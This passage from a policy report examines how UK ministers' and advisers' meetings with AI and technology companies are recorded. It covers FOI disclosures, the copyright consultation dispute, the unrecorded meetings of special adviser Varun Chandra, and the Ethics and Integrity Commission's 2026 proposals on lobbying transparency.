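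In April 2025 somebody sent DSIT a request of this kind, listing five of Kyle's meetings with their dates "from government transparency data". The meetings were with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and a group discussing AI regulation. DSIT replied on 5 June with its *Response* (2025), after almost twice the normal limit of 20 working days. It had briefings on file for all five meetings and readouts, or official notes of what people said, for most of them.

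The documents also show who represented Meta at a meeting on 9 July 2024. DSIT's entry lists only "Meta", but the papers it identified for that meeting are a briefing and a readout for Kyle's conversation with Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs. DSIT removed other material under six exemptions, including those for national security, unfinished policy and commercial interests. It argued that ministers and companies needed a "safe space" to explore ideas on AI policy.

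FOI requests can also reveal details of meetings before the transparency files are published. On 27 September 2024, before the quarter had ended, a requester asked about Amazon's £8 billion UK investment. Four weeks later, DSIT's *Response* (2024) confirmed that Kyle had met the company on 9 July and 3 September, and gave the agendas. The later transparency entry for the September meeting reads "priorities for the government across tech, competition, and online safety". The agenda included future data-centre investments and the public sector's use of cloud services, which the entry does not mention. It also listed topics to cover "if raised", starting with "CMA investigations". The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, also attended, though the entry in Kyle's file names only Amazon Web Services.

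### What the notes add

Democracy for Sale reported that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, asked Reeves and Kyle for their views on the CMA. The regulator was then looking into Amazon's investment in Anthropic and, separately, the strength of Amazon Web Services in the UK cloud market. According to the notes, Kyle replied that the CMA was independent but that ministers and their advisers were in regular contact with it. He offered to "advocate" for Amazon and called himself the "sector's champion".

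The CMA dropped the Anthropic case before the end of September. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* repeated the story as if there had been a single investigation, "later dropped", although the cloud investigation was still open when Democracy for Sale published. The notes show an offer of help to a company under investigation, which is serious in itself, but they do not show that Kyle acted on it. DSIT's files for the rest of 2024 list no meeting between him and the CMA, but this proves little, because departments do not have to publish ministers' meetings with other public bodies.

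The other disclosure concerns Google DeepMind. DSIT's entry for 24 July 2024 describes an "introductory discussion covering AI Opportunities in the UK and AI Safety". The notes obtained by Democracy for Sale record a 25-minute meeting at which Demis Hassabis agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Democracy for Sale's headline says Kyle asked him to do this, but the sentence it quotes from the notes records only that Hassabis agreed, which suggests that someone had proposed it.

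Google declined to comment and Amazon Web Services did not respond. DSIT said it would "always act in the public interest" and pointed to £44 billion of AI investment over the previous year.

Tech.eu obtained papers on three of Anthropic's four meetings with Kyle in early 2025. They show that Anthropic had asked to see both Kyle and Starmer. Kyle and the company discussed AI's energy needs, the Paris summit and the future of such summits. At one meeting, Kyle explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's entries for these meetings mention neither energy nor the renaming. Papers on the DeepMind meeting of 10 February show that Kyle asked for a follow-up discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at any task.

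Many requesters get less than this. mySociety found that one request about a Chancellor's meeting with Google's chief executive at Davos in 2020 produced redacted emails about the arrangements and little about what was discussed. It recommends asking for an internal review, because central government departments release more material after a quarter of such reviews.

Further appeals to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the FOI Act, can fail. One complaint concerned information DSIT had withheld about the Amazon investment. The ICO's decision, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), upheld the refusal on 5 December, more than a year after the meetings. In the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026) decision, a similar complaint about the Treasury's meetings with Amazon also failed, although the Treasury released more papers while the case was open.

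### Does access bring influence? The copyright dispute

Critics most often cite the government's plan on AI and copyright. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options. Its preferred option would have let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, told the Guardian that the number of meetings explained why this option "read like a wishlist from big tech". Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, called the result "capture". They argue that companies with far more access got the policy they wanted.

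The records support the first half of that claim. In the two years to October 2025, technology companies had more than three times as many meetings with ministers as organisations seeking to protect copyright, although the companies' meetings also covered many other subjects.

Contact on copyright itself was more even. DSIT recorded that Feryal Clark held two roundtables on 17 September 2024, three months before the consultation. One had 12 organisations, mostly from the technology sector, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The other had 14 from the creative industries, including UK Music, the Publishers Association and the actors' union Equity. Kyle discussed the policy with a roundtable of newspaper publishers in April 2025, and Kendall did so with Universal Music Group in October. The creative industries could reach ministers, so a simple lack of access does not explain the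 preferred option.

The companies did not get everything they wanted either. The Guardian's *Labour's open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul* (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI also opposed the plan. They may only have wanted a more generous one, but their opposition counts against the idea that ministers had simply adopted the industry's demands. By May 2025 a source close to Kyle was signalling that the opt-out was no longer the preferred option. Ministers had retreated after a public campaign by artists such as Paul McCartney and Elton John, while Kyle was meeting AI companies frequently. In the same month, though, ministers tried to block a House of Lords amendment that would have made AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted work.

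The Guardian disclosed that it belongs to the News Media Association, which opposes the government's proposal, so it has a stake in this dispute. Its figures come from public records, but its choice of copyright groups as a comparison is not neutral.

Starmer had made growth the test of new policy and saw AI as a way to achieve it. A government with that belief would tend to favour looser copyright rules even without lobbying at the meetings. It would also seek out AI companies, so the meetings could be a result of the policy as much as a cause. A former employee of a large technology company told the Guardian that promises of jobs and investment had always helped companies gain access to Whitehall. Another source said that the companies had built their relationships with Labour before the election, when ministerial records would not have included the contact.

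Democracy for Sale reported that Maggie Jones, a DSIT minister, speaking in the Lords, called the claim that the government only ever listened to big tech "as unfair as it is unfounded". The files support her in that the government did not listen only to big tech, but they do not show how much weight ministers gave to each side. Showing that would require evidence such as a company's proposal appearing in a draft soon after a meeting. Neither Democracy for Sale nor Tech.eu reported anything about copyright from the notes they obtained.

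## What do the records leave out, and would the proposed reforms fix it?

The transparency releases leave out companies' meetings with special advisers, their written messages to ministers and most conversations at party events. The entries are often vague and months old. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission (EIC), a standards body the government set up in October 2025, proposed changes that would deal with many of these problems.

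Keir Starmer commissioned the review on 11 March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). He was responding to the scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom he had sacked as ambassador to Washington. The EIC reported on 9 July. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) gives its main recommendations on lobbying:

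- a single searchable website that combines departments' releases with a register of lobbying
- monthly releases, with more detail on the purpose of each meeting
- special advisers' meetings with outside organisations in the releases
- informal contact in the releases, including WhatsApp messages and meetings at party conferences
- compulsory registration for everyone who lobbies the government, including companies' own staff

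### Special advisers

Varun Chandra, Starmer's chief business adviser, held 16 meetings with senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. No release listed them, because special advisers do not have to declare meetings with companies. The Guardian revealed them in May 2026, after 12 months of FOI requests. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* summarises the Guardian's findings.

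Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres and AI Growth Zones with Chandra. At least four meetings covered changes to regulation, including one in which Joel Kaplan of Meta gave feedback on Britain's "regulatory landscape". Chandra talked about Donald Trump with Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, at Davos in early 2025, and later briefed Smith on Trump's state visit. He also offered to help Oracle's UK head, Siobhan Wilson, meet Starmer, and did preparatory work for a meeting between Starmer and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

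In early 2025 Chandra discussed "removing barriers for businesses" with three Apple executives. On the same day, Reeves told regulators to cut rules that slow growth. The timing shows that Apple had access to Number 10 at a useful moment, but it is poor evidence that Apple influenced Reeves, who had presumably decided what to say before that day.

Chandra's sixteen meetings are a lot for one adviser. Kyle has 18 one-company entries with the main AI companies for 2025, though that figure covers a different set of companies and slightly different months. Chandra's real total may be higher, because the Cabinet Office refused to say whether he had met other companies, calling a request for all his external meetings "vexatious". It is therefore not known whether he met OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia.

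Downing Street replied that meeting businesses was a "core and entirely expected part" of his job, and that he had helped secure a trade deal with the US and record American investment. That is a reasonable defence of the meetings, but not of keeping them off the record, since ministers also meet businesses as part of their job and have to declare those meetings.

The EIC's proposal would close this gap, and Spotlight on Corruption argues that the government could adopt it without legislation. But the published records would still give only a date, a company and a short purpose for each meeting. Readers would have learned that Chandra met Oracle, but probably not that he offered to help its UK head see the Prime Minister.

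### Messages, calls and party events

The current guidance does not cover written messages, such as the WhatsApps a senior Palantir executive sent to Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister. The campaign group Foxglove released the messages in November 2026, and they include frequent requests for meetings (Campbell, 2026, *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*). In February the executive also sent a briefing note that argued for adding family doctors' records to the NHS data platform Palantir runs. Ministers had told MPs in 2023 that the platform would exclude those records.

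Foxglove, which wants the NHS to end Palantir's contract, says the secrecy shows that the firm knew how sensitive the idea was. No rule required either side to publish the note, so its absence from the record is weak evidence of motive. But the company argued directly to a minister for reversing a public commitment, and it did so in a note, which the releases do not cover.

Such messages would be harder to include than advisers' meetings, because a private office can log a WhatsApp message only if the minister passes it on. Transparency International UK has recommended banning personal phones for government business. The EIC's wider register would also help, because lobbyists would have to report their own messages.

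The government also briefs lobbyists in group phone calls. In February 2026 a peer asked why it would not disclose the dates of these calls or the names of the lobbying firms. The minister, Baroness Anderson, referred him to an earlier answer, according to the copy of the exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying* (2026).

Party conferences are easier to deal with, and the EIC would include informal meetings there in the releases. Its plan would probably leave two related gaps. Spotlight on Corruption wants the rules to state clearly that meetings with party donors count when they touch on government policy. It also wants Parliament to consider how to record the lobbying of opposition frontbenchers. Such lobbying matters for AI because technology companies reportedly built their relationships with Labour before it won the 2024 election. The EIC's plan would still leave this kind of contact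 out of the records.

### Meetings missing from the files

Departments don't publish some meetings that they should. The EIC asked Spotlight on Corruption, Transparency International UK and Unlock Democracy, which all campaign for stricter lobbying rules, to study the releases. They found "significant gaps" where officials had left out meetings known from other sources, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests “enormous room for improvement”*.

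Before Chandra joined the government, he ran Hakluyt, a business intelligence firm founded by former British spies. While there, he arranged a roundtable between finance executives and a Conservative cabinet minister. The government never properly disclosed the roundtable, according to openDemocracy's *Watchdog probing Starmer aide’s secret lobbying of Tory ministers*, and the lobbying watchdog began investigating Hakluyt after openDemocracy's findings.

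Nobody can say how common such omissions are, because finding one requires a second source. The EIC's plan would supply that source by having lobbyists and departments each report the same contact on the same website, so a meeting reported by only one side would stand out. Allott (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that the plan would also require the government to refuse lobbying meetings with unregistered organisations.

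The EIC suggests raising the maximum fine for lobbyists from £7,500 to £75,000, which is still a trivial sum for Google or Microsoft. To put some pressure on departments too, Spotlight on Corruption proposes that permanent secretaries could lose their bonuses over poor returns.

The exclusions for existing contracts and FOI-exempt meetings may also remain, since neither Spotlight on Corruption nor Allott mentions any proposal to change them. As AI companies sell more to the state, the contract exclusion could hide a growing share of their contact with ministers.

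### Short, late and scattered entries

Transparency International UK found that the purpose field averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, down from 13 in comparable data for 2024. Entries in Scotland's lobbying register averaged 118 words over the same period. DSIT's entry for Narayan's meeting with OpenAI in October 2025 has seven words.

Transparency International UK itself calls word count a crude measure. The two records also have different writers, since lobbyists write the Scottish entries and a minister's office writes the UK government ones. Still, the Scottish entries give the reason for a meeting, what the participants discussed and any outcomes they agreed. The most common descriptions in the UK files for 2025 included "to discuss the industrial strategy" and, despite the guidance, "introductory meeting".

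The researchers who reported to the EIC noticed no improvement in the meeting descriptions over three years. This makes it less likely that the eleven-fold rise in AI meetings since 2022 merely reflects better descriptions. It also suggests that the EIC's call for more detail will achieve little unless somebody enforces it.

The releases have become more punctual. Transparency International UK found that all four quarterly releases for 2025 met the government's own deadlines, although it called those deadlines generous. Records still appear three to six months after the meetings. The Treasury, for example, published its records for January to March 2026 on 25 June, according to Unlock Democracy's *Transparency campaigners welcome new lobbying Bill*.

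Under the EIC's plan, departments would submit returns every month and the government would publish them within two months. This would roughly halve the longest delays, but it would rarely inform the public before a decision. On 26 June 2025, DSIT published the entries for Kyle's January talks with companies about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, more than five months after he launched the plan. On the EIC's timetable, they would have appeared by about the start of April, more than two months after the launch.

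The files are also hard to find. Local Government Lawyer reports that departments publish ministers' releases in 24 different places each quarter, with varying formats and file names. A single website would solve this if it also handled inconsistencies in organisations' names. Transparency International UK wants each organisation to have a unique identifier, which would let one search find both "OpenAI" and "Open AI".

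### Why the lobbying register does not fill the gap

The UK's statutory register of consultant lobbyists covers only people who lobby for paying clients, so a company that sends its own chief executive or policy staff to see a minister does not have to register. In a Lords debate on 3 July 2026, Baroness Hayter pointed out that a small pressure group that hires an agency appears on the register, while a large technology company using its own staff does not (Hansard, *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill*, 2026). She said the register had just under 300 entries, compared with 1,500 in Scotland and 8,000 in Canada, where in-house lobbyists must register.

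Transparency International UK compared the register with official meeting records from 2020 and found that at most 4% of the lobbyists in those records had registered. Campaigners often say that the register covers 4% of lobbyists, but Transparency International UK described the data as inconclusive because the names were so hard to match. Doug Chalmers, chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, gives a range of 4–6% in the commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*. The exact share is uncertain, but the register clearly misses most lobbying.

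The register is little help even when a company hires a consultant. A release of meeting records may name the consultant but not the client, and if the register lists several clients for that consultant, a reader cannot tell which one the meeting was for.

Hayter's Bill would extend the register to in-house lobbyists. The Conservatives said they could not support it in its current form, because almost anyone who contacted a minister on an employer's behalf would have to register, at £1,000 a year. They argued that the cost and paperwork would discourage small businesses and charities from speaking to ministers. In response, the EIC proposes a sliding scale of fees, according to Unlock Democracy's *Government should seize chance to close lobbying loopholes and deliver full transparency* (2026). This would address the cost more than the paperwork. Neither is a serious obstacle for the large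 AI companies, which already employ policy staff.

At present, only contact with ministers and permanent secretaries triggers registration. The EIC would extend this to contact with special advisers, directors general, directors and equivalent advisers, whether paid or unpaid.

### The database promised in 2023

Two reviews recommended a single website in 2021, and the Conservative government promised an "integrated transparency platform" in July 2023. It said it would "look to move" to monthly releases once departments had adopted the platform (quoted in Spotlight on Corruption, 2024). Labour then decided to keep publishing meeting records quarterly.

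Since then, ministers have mostly avoided the question. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records two replies from Abena Oppong-Asare, a Cabinet Office minister. In March 2025, she answered a question about progress by pointing to the new monthly register of gifts. In April, she answered a request for a searchable database covering all departments by saying that the data was already available as CSV files. But a reader who wants every meeting with Google still has to find, download and combine dozens of those files.

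Transparency International UK told the EIC that the government had allocated no funding to the project. In the Lords debate in July 2026, the Conservatives said it "appears to have been scrapped".

Ten days later, the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the Cabinet Office could refuse a request for the estimated cost of a single portal (*Cabinet Office*, 2026). The exemption it applied covers information about the formulation or development of government policy, which suggests that the Cabinet Office had not formally abandoned the portal. Without the figure, the public cannot judge whether cost is a good reason for the delay.

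### Waiting for a response to the EIC

Baroness Anderson said in a letter of 11 May 2026 that the government aimed to respond to EIC reports within about six weeks, which meant around 20 August for the lobbying report (Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Letter from Baroness Anderson*). The Labour MP Phil Brickell wrote on 24 November that the government had still not responded (in Geoghegan, 2026, *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*). He was due to press ministers on the report in a Commons debate the next day.

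The change of Prime Minister explains only some of the delay. Burnham took office 11 days after the EIC reported, but in October Chalmers wrote that "momentum has slowed" on standards reform and that the government risked losing the chance for major improvements.

Governments have let earlier proposals lapse. Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying* (2025) shows that in July 2025 Starmer's government declined to respond in full to a committee of MPs' report on lobbying, partly because the committee had published it under the Conservatives. The compulsory register would probably need an Act of Parliament, so it could take years even with the government's support. Publishing records monthly and disclosing advisers' meetings need only a decision by ministers, so they are a better early test of Burnham's intentions.

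### Tracing AI meetings after DSIT

The abolition of DSIT makes the lack of a single database a bigger problem, because readers now have to combine files from at least three departments. Counts based on DSIT's files also won't be comparable with later ones, because no successor has the same remit.

The immediate risk is that some meetings are never published. These could include the meetings in DSIT's April to June return and those from its last three weeks, in July, which fall in a quarter that its successors will report. After the Foreign Office merged with the Department for International Development in September 2020, the new department went about a year without publishing its ministers' meetings. That need not happen again, particularly as departments have become more punctual since then. But when MPs asked in February 2025 whether the Cabinet Office monitored compliance, the minister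 replied that departments were responsible for their own data, according to Parallel Parliament. It is therefore unclear who would be responsible for the returns of a department that no longer exists.

Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was answering MPs' questions by 12 November, but the department's first meetings file is not due until the end of December.

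The Prime Minister's adviser on AI is an obvious contact for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If that person is a special adviser, their meetings with these companies could also be left out of the records, as Chandra's were.
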